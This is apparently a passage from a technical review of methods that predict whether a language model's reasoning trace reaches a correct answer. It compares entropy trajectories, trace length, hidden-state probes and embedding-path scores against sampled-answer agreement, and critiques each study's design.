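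In their second experiment, Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of Llama's activations, to predict the answer distribution at each token. On ten questions, the probe's average error, measured by KL divergence (zero for a perfect prediction), was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. As a control, they gave the same text to a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained a probe on its activations. That probe's error was 0.19, so most of the information the first probe needed was available from the text, and Llama's activations added a smaller amount. The probes were tested on held-out tokens, not held-out questions, so they may have learned a good deal about each response. It is therefore still unclear whether a probe could replace resampling on a new question.

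## Token probabilities and length along the trace

Resampling can take hundreds of extra continuations for a single trace. Token probabilities take none, because the model computes them anyway as it writes. A tester who keeps one number from each token's distribution gets a time series. The most common choice is the entropy of the next token,

$$h_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid Q,C_{1:t-1})\log p(v\mid Q,C_{1:t-1}),$$

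where $Q$ is the question, $C_{1:t-1}$ is the trace before token $t$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exact value needs white-box access, but some interfaces return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which is enough for an approximation.

This entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, not about the answer. It can be high where a sentence could begin with "So" or "Then", and close to zero while the model copies out a wrong number. By the chain rule, the expected sum of $h_t$ over a whole response is the joint entropy $H(R,A)$, which mixes uncertainty about the answer with variation in wording. The entropy of resampled answers must fall on average along the trace, but $h_t$ need not, so a fall in $h_t$ is an empirical finding about the model.

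### Same average, different shape

Take two traces of eight tokens, the second with the entropies of the first in reverse order:

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at each token (nats) | 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the first quarter | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the middle half | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the last quarter | 0.2 | 1.0 |
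| Slope per token | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| $r^2$ | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The slope comes from fitting a straight line to the series,

$$m=\frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(h_t-\bar h)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2},$$

and $r^2$, the linearity, is the share of the variance that the line explains. A score based on the overall mean can't tell the two traces apart, but the slope can. Linearity is the same for both, since it doesn't depend on direction. The means of the first and last quarters also show which way the entropy moved, so a classifier that already has them may gain little from the slope.

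Real series are much noisier, so testers often smooth them with a moving average. A three-token average turns Trace A into 0.93, 0.70, 0.67, 0.53, 0.50, 0.27, which removes the jump from 0.4 to 0.8 at the fifth token. This helps if the jump was only a choice of wording, but it hides useful evidence if the jump was where the model went wrong.

### Thirty features of a trace

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracks three measures at each token. The first is entropy, as above. The second is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. These two can rank uncertainty differently. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum of 0.25, but the entropy is only 0.69 nats. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.15 and a thousand others share the rest equally, $p(1-p)$ falls to 0.13, but the entropy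 rises to about 6.3 nats.

Their third measure is the squared length of the gradient of $p$ with respect to all the model's parameters. It is large when a small change to the parameters would change the probability a lot, and they use it to approximate how poorly the training data determined the prediction. They compute all three measures for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gives six series. Each series has five features (the three means in the table, the slope and $r^2$), for a total of 30.

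Five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from GSM8K and from ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. The models decoded greedily. A logistic regression then learned to predict from the 30 features whether the final answer was right, with a separate fit for each model and dataset. These are its AUROCs on held-out questions, next to those of Self-Certainty, an earlier score based on how far the token distributions are from uniform:

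| Model | GSM8K, 30 features | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, 30 features | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The GSM8K results are fairly good, but two of the five ProntoQA results are close to chance. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, Grünefeld and colleagues also compare their result of 0.783 with 0.702 for a method that examines the model's internal computation graph. Both of the methods they compare against score a single trace, and one needs no training on labelled answers. They do not compare their method with agreement among sampled answers, stated confidence or trace length.

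Most of the signal is in the next-token series. For Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, the five features of next-token entropy reached 0.788 on their own, against 0.807 for all 30. How much of this comes from the shape of the series is less clear, because wrong traces mostly had higher uncertainty throughout, which a plain average would detect. Slope and linearity made up a larger share of the classifier's weights as it saw more of each trace, but when features overlap, their weights don't reliably show how much each one adds. Comparing the classifier with and without these two shape features would test this directly.

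The shapes also varied between models. Linearity was higher for correct traces in Llama 3.1 and higher for wrong ones in the reasoning models. According to the paper's abstract, correct traces have the steeper decline, but according to its discussion, wrong ones do. The feature-by-feature analysis mostly supports the abstract.

Prediction from the first 300 tokens of a GSM8K trace reached an AUROC of up to 0.801, nearly as good as prediction from the whole trace. But GSM8K solutions are short. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measured an average of 235 tokens for a larger Qwen 2.5 model on the same benchmark. For models that write solutions of about that length, most traces end within the first 300 tokens. The result would be stronger evidence of early warning for the reasoning models, whose traces can run past 2,000 tokens.

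### Does the tail contain the answer?

A stricter experiment gives the classifier nothing but the numbers. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, withhold the question, the text of the trace, the hidden states and the text of the answer. What remains is one confidence value per token,

$$c_t=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_t(j),$$

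where $P_t(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token and $k=20$. The formula looks upside down, since it averages negative log-probabilities and calls a high value confident. It works because a distribution with one dominant token leaves very little for the others. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69.

The classifier, a small neural network called NeuralConf, was trained on traces from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model. The model produced 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and the science subjects of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark). No question appeared in both training and test data. Using only the final segment of a trace, NeuralConf separated right traces from wrong ones better than the segment's average confidence did. This held at every segment length from 4 to 2,048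 tokens, and NeuralConf generally did better with longer segments. On ReClor, a harder multiple-choice reading benchmark, it was only modestly above chance with the 1.5B model and considerably better with a 7B one.

Liu and colleagues slid a 64-token window along the traces and found that confidence usually predicted correctness better in windows closer to the end. Final segments were also generally better predictors than opening segments of equal length. The researchers suggest that late confidence may reflect whether the reasoning is converging on a right or a wrong answer.

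A simpler explanation is that part of the tail signal may be a version of answer probability, which already belongs to final-answer analysis. The paper defines the series over the whole response, which ends in the answer, and describes no step that removes the answer's tokens. The classifier isn't given the answer's text, but its input probably includes how confidently the model wrote it. This is unlikely to be the whole signal, because longer segments helped and windows away from the end were still informative. But reasoning models often write up their solution after they finish thinking, so even a window a few hundred tokens from the end may cover text written after the answer was settled. Cutting each series just before the answer first appears and retraining the classifier would test this explanation.

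If the classifier does depend on the answer's tokens, it may not transfer well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 12 confidence signals on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. (Two Qwen 3 models count twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.) For a single model, the AUROC of entropy at the answer tokens ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks. In a combined score for Qwen 3 8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. Althoubi takes the negative weight to mean that a confidently written answer is more likely to be wrong. But the weight only shows the effect with the other signals held fixed, so a higher log-probability, taken alone, might still make a correct answer more likely.

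### Trace length as the simplest rival

Trace length can be measured without token probabilities. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, although the two sets of lengths overlapped substantially. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, propose length as a standard baseline. They tested six reasoning models derived from Qwen 2.5 on ten datasets, mostly of knowledge and multiple-choice questions, using three ways of asking the models to state their confidence.

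On average, the AUROC of trace length was within two to three points (on a scale of 100) of the AUROC of stated confidence. The sum of the two scores did better than either alone. Each score was first rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across a dataset, with shorter traces counting as more confident. For the 32B models, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. So length contains information that stated confidence lacks, even when the model states its confidence after writing the trace.

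Their explanation is that uncertain models write more *forking tokens*, words such as "maybe" and "wait" that tend to occur where next-token entropy is high. The median correlation between the number of forking tokens and trace length was well over 0.8. For OpenThinker2-32B, trace length scored an average of 72.8 across the ten datasets and the number of forking tokens scored 73.8. The probability of the whole sequence scored 74.4, about a point and a half more than length.

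Althoubi's results suggest instead that longer traces may simply contain more of these words. For Qwen 3 8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a count of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807. The AUROC fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict. This is one model on one benchmark, but any score that counts events in a trace needs the same check. *SELFDOUBT* uses the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking, which should depend less on length than a count does. Its abstract describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

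Devic and colleagues at least partly ruled out two other explanations. The first is question difficulty, but length still predicted errors among questions of similar rated difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty more strictly by comparing responses to the same question. When a model got a question right in some of ten attempts and wrong in others, the wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one small reasoning model and 5,910 for another. The second explanation is that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, divides each response's training signal by its length, so a long wrong response gets a weaker penalty per token. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with and without this division. Length predicted errors with an average AUROC of 58.5 with the division and 59.1 without it, up from 55.8 before training. The effect evidently doesn't require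 the division, although the effect was small in this experiment.

Althoubi's results on mathematics contradict their further conclusion that length becomes useful only after a model has had reasoning training. On MATH-500, length had AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929, with almost the same average for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training. The findings probably differ because the questions do. Length scored 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. Its AUROC was also 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, a larger drop than for most of the other signals. A length cut-off chosen on one kind of question is therefore unlikely to suit another.

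Length is a particular problem for slopes. Suppose entropy falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.2 nats. The slope is about −0.004 per token over 200 tokens, but about −0.0004 over 2,000. Unless the tester rescales position to run from 0 to 1, a longer trace will have a flatter slope even if its entropy falls by the same amount. Grünefeld and colleagues found that wrong traces mostly had flatter slopes, as would be expected if the wrong traces were longer. NeuralConf could also pick up length, because its input includes the beginning of a short trace but only the end of a long one. Neither study reports a length baseline, so it is unclear whether their shape features add any information beyond length.

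### Comparisons with sampled answers

Grünefeld and colleagues compare their scores only with other scores for a single response, as do Devic and colleagues in their main experiments. These results are relevant to the information question but do not settle the prediction question. The other studies include sampled answers, in different ways.

Liu and colleagues used NeuralConf scores to weight votes among 128 traces per question. They added each trace's score to the total for its answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Accuracy was higher than under majority voting, rising from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH, and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions per benchmark, these gains amount to about two, one and two questions. NeuralConf was also trained on labelled answers, which majority voting doesn't use. The comparison tests how well each method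 chooses an answer, so it doesn't show whether NeuralConf would flag errors better than the level of agreement among the 128 answers.

Zhao's comparison is more relevant and uses a series that is closer to resampling than to token probabilities. After each reasoning step, the model writes five short completions, and Zhao measures the entropy of their answers. Zhao calls a trace monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats between steps. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K questions, 68.8% of the monotone traces reached the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the others. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness, so Zhao concludes that the shape of the curve matters rather than the size of the fall.

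The gap of 22 points is probably too high. Three further runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, and a run on all 1,319 test questions gave 11.5. Accuracy in the full run works out to about 90%, compared with 63% in the pilot, which drew its questions from the same test set. Chance can't explain that difference, so something else must have changed between the two runs. On MATH-500, the gap was 33 points.

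Sampling noise also makes monotone traces hard to interpret. If the true answer distribution is an even split that never changes, entropy estimated from five answers will still rise at about a quarter of the steps, but it never rises if all the completions agree. A trace can be monotone because the model had little uncertainty from the start, which a few sampled answers would also reveal, or because the trace had few steps where entropy could rise. It can be monotone even when the leading answer changes.

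In the pilot, simpler methods did as well or better. Zhao compared the accuracy of the 73.7% of questions that each score ranked as most reliable:

| Score | Accuracy on the questions kept | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 3 full answers | 70.6% | 831 |
| Agreement among 5 full answers | 69.7% | 1,386 |
| Monotone entropy | 68.8% | about 1,500 |
| Trace length, shortest first | 65.6% | about 235 |

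Sampling three answers did slightly better and used just over half the tokens. Length did worse at this cut-off, but it tied with monotone entropy over the whole curve of risk against coverage (areas of 0.310 and 0.311, where lower is better). Zhao also fitted a model that controlled for trace length, question length and agreement among three answers, and monotone traces still had 2.4 times the odds of being right (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0). This is the best evidence here that a shape feature adds information beyond both length and sampled answers. But it comes from the pilot, and agreement among three answers is a coarse control because it can take only three values.

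Althoubi tested more broadly whether combining signals adds value. Agreement among eight answers was the strongest single signal. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 to 0.956 for the Qwen 3 models. Length came fairly close without any extra samples, at 0.838 to 0.929 across all eight models. Althoubi then combined agreement with five other kinds of signal, including length, token entropy and log-probability, and fitted the weights on MATH-500. The combination raised AUROC over agreement alone by an average of 0.012 across all five benchmarks, but the average change on the four benchmarks not used for fitting was −0.0003. The combination used one summary value for each kind of signal and no slopes, so this result doesn't rule out a gain from the signals' shape along the trace.

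## Embedding the written reasoning as a path

Text embeddings capture, at least roughly, what a text means, which token probabilities and trace length do not. A tester can cut a trace into pieces, embed each piece and treat the vectors as a path. This works through any interface that returns text, but the vectors describe the trace's wording and topic, not the internal activations behind it.

In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues embed the written reasoning as a path, measure how close its end comes to each possible answer, and turn the distances into a confidence score.

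### From distances to a confidence score

The model receives a multiple-choice question without its options and writes four traces at a temperature of 0.7. The tester cuts each trace into overlapping 30-word windows, starting a new one every 15 words, and embeds each window. A 300-word trace gives 19 windows. The tester also embeds the text of the four options to get the *anchors*, the fixed points for comparison with the path.

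The comparison uses only the penultimate window of each trace. If $\mathbf z^{(k)}$ is the embedding of that window in trace $k$, and $\mathbf y_j$ is the embedding of option $j$, the average cosine distance is

$$D_j=\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(1-\frac{\mathbf z^{(k)}\cdot\mathbf y_j}{\|\mathbf z^{(k)}\|\,\|\mathbf y_j\|}\right).$$

The method picks the nearest option, $\hat y$. Its confidence in that pick is a softmax over the four distances,

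$$\mathrm{Geo}=\frac{e^{\beta D_{\hat y}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta D_j}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ is the only parameter, and the tester fits it on questions with known answers. A negative slope means closer options are more likely to be right. The fitted slopes were between about −22 and −30.

Suppose the distances are 0.20, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.30, and the slope is −25. The four exponentials are $e^{-5}$, $e^{-6.25}$, $e^{-6.75}$ and $e^{-7.5}$, or about 0.0067, 0.0019, 0.0012 and 0.0006. The first makes up about 65% of the total, so the nearest option gets a confidence of 0.65.

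The score depends only on the differences between the distances. Adding 0.3 to all four would still give 0.65, so a trace that ends far from every option can score as well as one that ends close to the chosen option. Averaging also hides disagreement between traces. Suppose two traces end at 0.15 from the first option and 0.30 from the second, while the other two end at 0.25 and 0.20. The averages are 0.20 and 0.25, the same as in the example, even though half of the traces end closer to the second option.

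### What the score predicts

The main tests used MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and GPQA Diamond. These are the AUROCs of the distance score, next to those of a score for how much the path moves:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions | Distance to options | Movement between windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,272 | 0.821 | 0.558 |
| MedQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,271 | 0.753 | 0.490 |
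| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 117 | 0.710 | 0.593 |
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 187 | 0.750 | 0.496 |

Movement is the average cosine distance between neighbouring windows, and less movement is taken as a sign of more confidence. It is the closest feature in the study to a measure of instability, but it performs close to chance. The signal comes from where the trace ends, and the amount of movement adds very little.

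Both columns measure whether the option nearest to the traces was right. Users usually want to know whether the model's own answer was right, which can differ because the model never saw the options and one was selected by its distance from the traces. This target may also understate how well movement predicts wrong answers, since a model could reason erratically, give a wrong answer, and still end nearest to the right option. Exact agreement among the model's short answers also predicted this target poorly, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63.

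The GPQA result for Gemini also rests on only 117 of the 198 questions. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues had the models condense each trace to a short answer, and they dropped any question on which this failed for one or more traces. If condensing fails more often on muddled traces, they lost some of the questions on which a warning would be most useful.

The score also depends on how capable the model is. In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.76 on MedQA and 0.54 on GPQA, where the nearest option was right only a third of the time.

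### Windows, encoders and anchors

Windows of 20, 30 and 40 words gave similar results, while those shorter than 15 or longer than 50 did worse. A very short window may hold only a fragment of a sentence, and a long one blends several steps into a single vector.

The choice of encoder matters more. The main results use Google's gemini-embedding-001, which turns each window into 3,072 numbers. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used an independent encoder, E5-large-v2, to repeat a comparison with self-consistency. The distance score from four traces still beat the vote share from eight, by a median of 0.027 in AUROC across six combinations of benchmark and model. The advantage was smaller than with the original encoder, and for Gemini on GPQA the vote share did better.

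An encoder may simply respond to technical terms that the trace shares with an option. To test this, they replaced the content words in MedQA with arbitrary codes, using new codes for every question. The AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.673 for Gemini and from 0.760 to 0.666 for Claude. They treat what remains as a lower bound on the structural part of the signal. That bound may be too high, because a given word presumably gets the same code in a question's trace and options, so plain word overlap would survive the masking. Counting the words that the penultimate window shares with each option would be an easy and useful baseline.

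Removing the part of the score that trace length could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.008. The score is therefore unlikely to be just a proxy for trace length, though several of the scores based on token probabilities could still be.

Of all the design choices, the anchors made the most difference. On GPQA, the study compared three kinds:

| Anchor | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
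| The model's own short answer | 0.437 | 0.319 |
| The end of the model's own trace | 0.479 | 0.450 |
| The benchmark's answer options | 0.710 | 0.750 |

When the anchors came from the model's own output, performance fell to chance or below. Short answers from the four traces are often identical, which leaves no alternatives to compare. If the end of a trace is used as an anchor, the trace always finishes close to it, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The method therefore needs a list of possible answers from another source. A multiple-choice test supplies one, but most questions that people ask a language model don't come with options.

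The embeddings of the answer options also have to capture what the options mean. The embedding of "acute pancreatitis" is close to those of many related terms, but the embedding of "18" probably isn't. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) used the model's own token vectors to compare the correct answer with each mathematical solution as it grew. Similarity generally rose for both correct and wrong solutions, and the two sets of curves were hard to tell apart. So the good results on medical and science questions may not carry over to arithmetic.

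A fair amount of the match comes from the question rather than the reasoning. On GPQA, an embedding of the question alone separated the right answer from similar wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.665. With the end of Gemini's traces, the AUROC rose to 0.797.

### The last two windows

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues chose the penultimate window in advance because they expected the final one to restate the answer. In the 300-word trace, the final window covers words 271 to 300 and the penultimate one covers words 256 to 285, so this choice leaves out only the last 15 words. A model can easily name its answer before then. It takes a separate test to show whether the score still works when the answer is removed.

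To see where in the trace the signal was strongest, they refitted the slope at each of the last eight windows on GPQA. In the final window, the slope was positive, at +22.1 for Gemini and +23.7 for Claude, meaning that the right option tended to be further from the trace than the wrong ones. One window earlier, the slopes were negative, at −43.4 and −28.8, so a test using only the final window would have led to the opposite conclusion about distance. The slopes were steepest two windows before the final one, at −48.9 and −39.1, and faded towards zero in earlier windows.

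Their explanation is that the final window lies closest to the answer the model is about to give, whether or not that answer is right. Their figures don't fit this well. The option nearest to the final window was right on 21% of the questions for Gemini and 22% for Claude, slightly worse than picking at random. In another part of the study, majority votes by the same two models were right on 78% and 70% of GPQA questions. If the final window were closest to the model's answer, the nearest option should have been right about as often as the model was. Something else must move that window away from the right option, perhaps a peculiarity in how the models end their GPQA solutions, but they don't identify it.

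The flip occurred only on GPQA. On MedQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, the slope was strongly negative in both of the last two windows. The slopes also don't fully support the paper's claim that the signal peaks in the penultimate window everywhere. On GPQA, the slope was steepest one window earlier for both models. For Claude on MedQA, it was steeper in the final window (−62.7) than in the penultimate one (−57.8). A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean a better predictor, because the slope also depends on how widely the distances are spread. AUROC at each position would be a better comparison. The safest conclusion is that the useful part of the trace is near the end, but the last words can be misleading.

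*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) seems to point the other way. It compared each step of a trace with the final conclusion, starting a new step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", and found that early steps, especially the first, were already strongly aligned with the conclusion. But closeness to the model's own conclusion differs from the ability to separate right options from wrong ones. An opening step that restates the problem and tries the obvious method will share much of its vocabulary with the conclusion even when both are wrong.

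### Movement, smoothness and shape

A low score for movement is less surprising given that the measure adds up the size of each step and ignores its direction. A trace that goes steadily from one topic to another can have the same movement as one that keeps switching between two methods. A sound solution to a problem with several parts may have to change topic often, while a model that repeats the same mistake in slightly different words will hardly move at all.

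Embeddings can also register unimportant changes. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered programming prompts step by step and measured how far the model's written explanation drifted from the original. At a cosine distance of about 0.30, the explanation sounded noticeably different, but in more than half of the cases with at least that much drift, the code still passed the original tests. The model had described the task differently while using the same algorithm, so a tester who took the drift as a sign of instability would have been wrong.

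Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested similar features on questions that involve images, audio and video. An auxiliary model divides each trace into steps, and an encoder embeds them. *Smoothness* is the average similarity of neighbouring steps,

$$S_{\text{smooth}}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} S(r_i,r_{i+1}),$$

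where $m$ is the number of steps and $S$ rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1. *Density* does the same for every pair of steps. *Convergence* measures whether later steps come closer to the model's answer, and *grounding* compares each step with the images, audio or video in the question.

They use these scores to weight votes. Suppose four of six traces answer 18 and each have a smoothness of 0.9, while the other two answer 12 and each have a smoothness of 0.6. The weighted share for 18 is $3.6/(3.6+1.2)=0.75$, up from an ordinary vote share of 0.67. If all six traces answer 18, however, the weighted share is 1 whatever their smoothness, so the formula can't mark a unanimous answer as uncertain, which is where a trajectory score would be most valuable.

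With traces from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, smoothness had an average AUROC of 0.609 across four groups of questions, compared with 0.593 for self-consistency. With an open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, both scored 0.656. Much of smoothness's performance comes from the votes included in its weighted score. When Ghinassi and colleagues compared only questions with equal vote shares, smoothness averaged 0.533 for Gemini and 0.539 for MiniCPM. It differed detectably from chance in two of the eight combinations of model and question type, and its best result was 0.601. This agrees with the weak result for movement in the other study. Here, the target was the model's most frequent answer.

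Other researchers ignore the order of the steps and study the shape of the whole cloud of points. The usual tool is persistent homology, which connects points within a certain distance of one another, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. *The Shape of Reasoning* (Tan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to traces on AIME competition problems to predict how closely each trace aligned with a solution written by a human expert. Its result therefore concerns the quality of the reasoning, not the correctness of the answer.

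Averaged over eight models, these features explained 23.6% of the variance in alignment, against 6.4% for simpler features of a graph built from the same steps. The first figure is inflated because there were 28 features and 180 observations per model, and 28 columns of random numbers would explain about 15% of the variance. After the standard correction for the number of features, the averages were 11.2% and 3.2%. The alignment measure and the features use the same embeddings, so quirks of the encoder could produce some of the relationship. Tan, Lee and colleagues warn that using a different encoder, or dividing the trace differently, can create or remove loops without any change in the logic.

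It isn't clear what a loop means. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) links tighter clouds to more coherent reasoning, and loops that form early and disappear later to good reasoning, but it adds that long-lasting loops need not be meaningful. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) builds the shape from words that occur in the same sentence instead of from sentence embeddings, and hypothesizes that better reasoning has a simpler shape. None of this yet tests whether shape predicts wrong answers better than a few sampled answers would.

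### Does distance add anything to the votes?

A fair comparison between distance and self-consistency has to score the same answer with both. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues did this on open-ended questions, using possible answers proposed by a second model as anchors in place of the options. The researchers then took the answer with the most votes and tested whether distance or vote share better predicted if it was right. Across 18 combinations of benchmark, model and proposer, using distance instead of vote share raised AUROC by a median of 0.060.

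This is the study's most relevant result for the prediction question, because the gain can't come from switching to a better answer. Some of the gain may come from finer resolution, since vote shares often tie and distances rarely do. The vote share is also a fairly weak baseline. Del and colleagues found that combining it with stated confidence did much better, and the fixed-answer test doesn't include that combination.

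A stricter analysis in the paper's appendix is less favourable. It combined distances with vote shares in one model, and kept the test questions out of both the fitting and the standardisation of the distances. The AUROC was 0.70 on GPQA, 0.78 on MedQA and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. The gap in vote share between the two leading options alone had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.78 and 0.69, which the researchers call a statistical tie. With about 200 questions in each set, the analysis could have missed a small real gain, but probably not a large one.

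The paper's headline result is larger, but nobody could obtain it in use because it requires knowing the correct answer. It combines distance with stated confidence and a feature called *coverage*, which measures how easily another model finds the correct answer. To compute coverage, a proposer model generates three pools of possible answers, and a judge model checks whether they contain the correct one, which the appendix confirms the judge is given.

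With coverage included, four traces beat self-consistency with eight in all six multiple-choice settings, by a median of 0.075. The paper also reports that the combined system costs about half as much as self-consistency with ten samples. Neither figure applies to a new question with an unknown answer. On the open-ended questions, these were the median AUROCs over the 18 combinations:

| Features | Median AUROC | Available for a new question? |
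|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.72 | No |
| Distance features | 0.66 | Yes |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | Yes |
| Distance and stated confidence | 0.69 | Yes |
| All three | 0.78 | No |

Coverage was the best of the three by itself, so removing it lowers performance considerably. The distance features in this table also include the concentration and entropy of the votes, so the 0.66 doesn't come from geometry alone. In realistic use, someone would get about 0.69 from four or five traces, a proposer model and a question about confidence. That may still be useful, but it is much more modest than the abstract's claim.

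### When every trace misses the right option

A distance score can show that a trace is heading firmly towards an option, but not that the option is right. To see how much this matters, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues divided questions into three groups. In the first, the option with the most votes was right. In the second, it was wrong, but at least one of five traces reached the right option. In the third, no trace reached it.

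On MedQA, the model that combined distances with votes gave the three groups average confidences of 0.89, 0.51 and 0.80, so errors in the third group scored almost as high as correct answers. These errors resemble the self-consistent errors that Tan, Sun and colleagues isolated, because the votes in this group were nearly as concentrated as in the first. A strict confidence cut-off would remove many errors on which the traces disagree but leave many on which they agree.

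A score based on the gap between the two closest options separated the third group from the first with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.88 across six combinations of benchmark and model, compared with only 0.48 to 0.61 for the vote share. These measurements suggest that traces in the third group can be partly distinguished from correct ones, although the paper describes them as indistinguishable by construction. If this result holds up, distance contains a signal about errors that agreement among answers misses, and the claim about trajectories depends on such a signal.

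Some questions in the third group may instead be ones where the model reasoned correctly and the method matched its trace to the wrong option. The anchors in this test were short paragraphs in which another model argued for each option, and sometimes these paragraphs were very similar. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 65% where the anchors were most distinct and 45% where they were most alike. A poor match would also tend to produce a small gap between the two closest options, so the score could be detecting failures of the anchors. People could settle this by reading the traces in the third group and checking which answer each one reached.

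### Embedding complete responses instead

A simpler use of embeddings gives each complete response a single point and measures how far apart the points are. This is much closer to semantic entropy than to a path, because it compares samples with one another and discards the order of the reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, scale the embedding $\mathbf u_i$ of each response to length 1, take the average $\bar{\mathbf u}$, and add up the distances from it:

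$$\mathrm{RDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\mathbf u_i-\bar{\mathbf u}\|_1.$$

RDS stands for radial dispersion score, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. For four responses in two dimensions, the score is 0 if all of them lie at $(1,0)$, 3 if one moves to $(0,1)$, and 4 if two do. Unlike semantic entropy, the method doesn't have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. But rewording alone increases the score, a problem that grouping by meaning avoids.

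Nguyen and colleagues tested RDS on four datasets, using ten responses per question from four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.789, compared with 0.756 for self-consistency and 0.697 for semantic entropy. The gap between RDS and self-consistency was larger on GPQA, where RDS scored 0.630 to 0.675 and self-consistency scored 0.516 to 0.598. Self-consistency is at a disadvantage with free-form answers if it counts two correct answers as disagreeing because their wording differs. Nguyen and colleagues also marked a GPQA answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, which is a rough standard for graduate-level science.

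*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also measures the spread of a batch of responses, and uses the batch's extreme points to help identify the least reliable ones. It presents spread as a proxy for the risk of a false answer, not a guarantee. In *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) embedded the answers from 25 attempts at each problem and found that accuracy fell as the spread grew. They acknowledge that spread misses consistent errors, as semantic entropy does.

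The spread of answers still makes a good opponent for the path. Ghinassi and colleagues compared both on questions with equal vote shares. They included a version of RDS and also Semantic Volume, which measures how much space the answer embeddings span. These are the average AUROCs over the four groups of questions:

| Score | What it embeds | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
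| Smoothness | Steps of the trace | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| Average grounding | Steps of the trace and the media | 0.533 | 0.528 |
| RDS | Sampled answers | 0.580 | 0.542 |
| Semantic Volume | Sampled answers | 0.581 | 0.559 |

On average, the answers were more informative about errors than the steps were. Much of RDS's lead on Gemini comes from audio questions, where RDS reached 0.751 and smoothness only 0.515. The order reversed for MiniCPM on open-ended questions that combine sound and images, where smoothness reached 0.601 and RDS 0.475. That group had only 200 test questions, but the steps there carried some information about errors that neither the votes nor the spread of the answers supplied.

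## Reading the path from the model's hidden states

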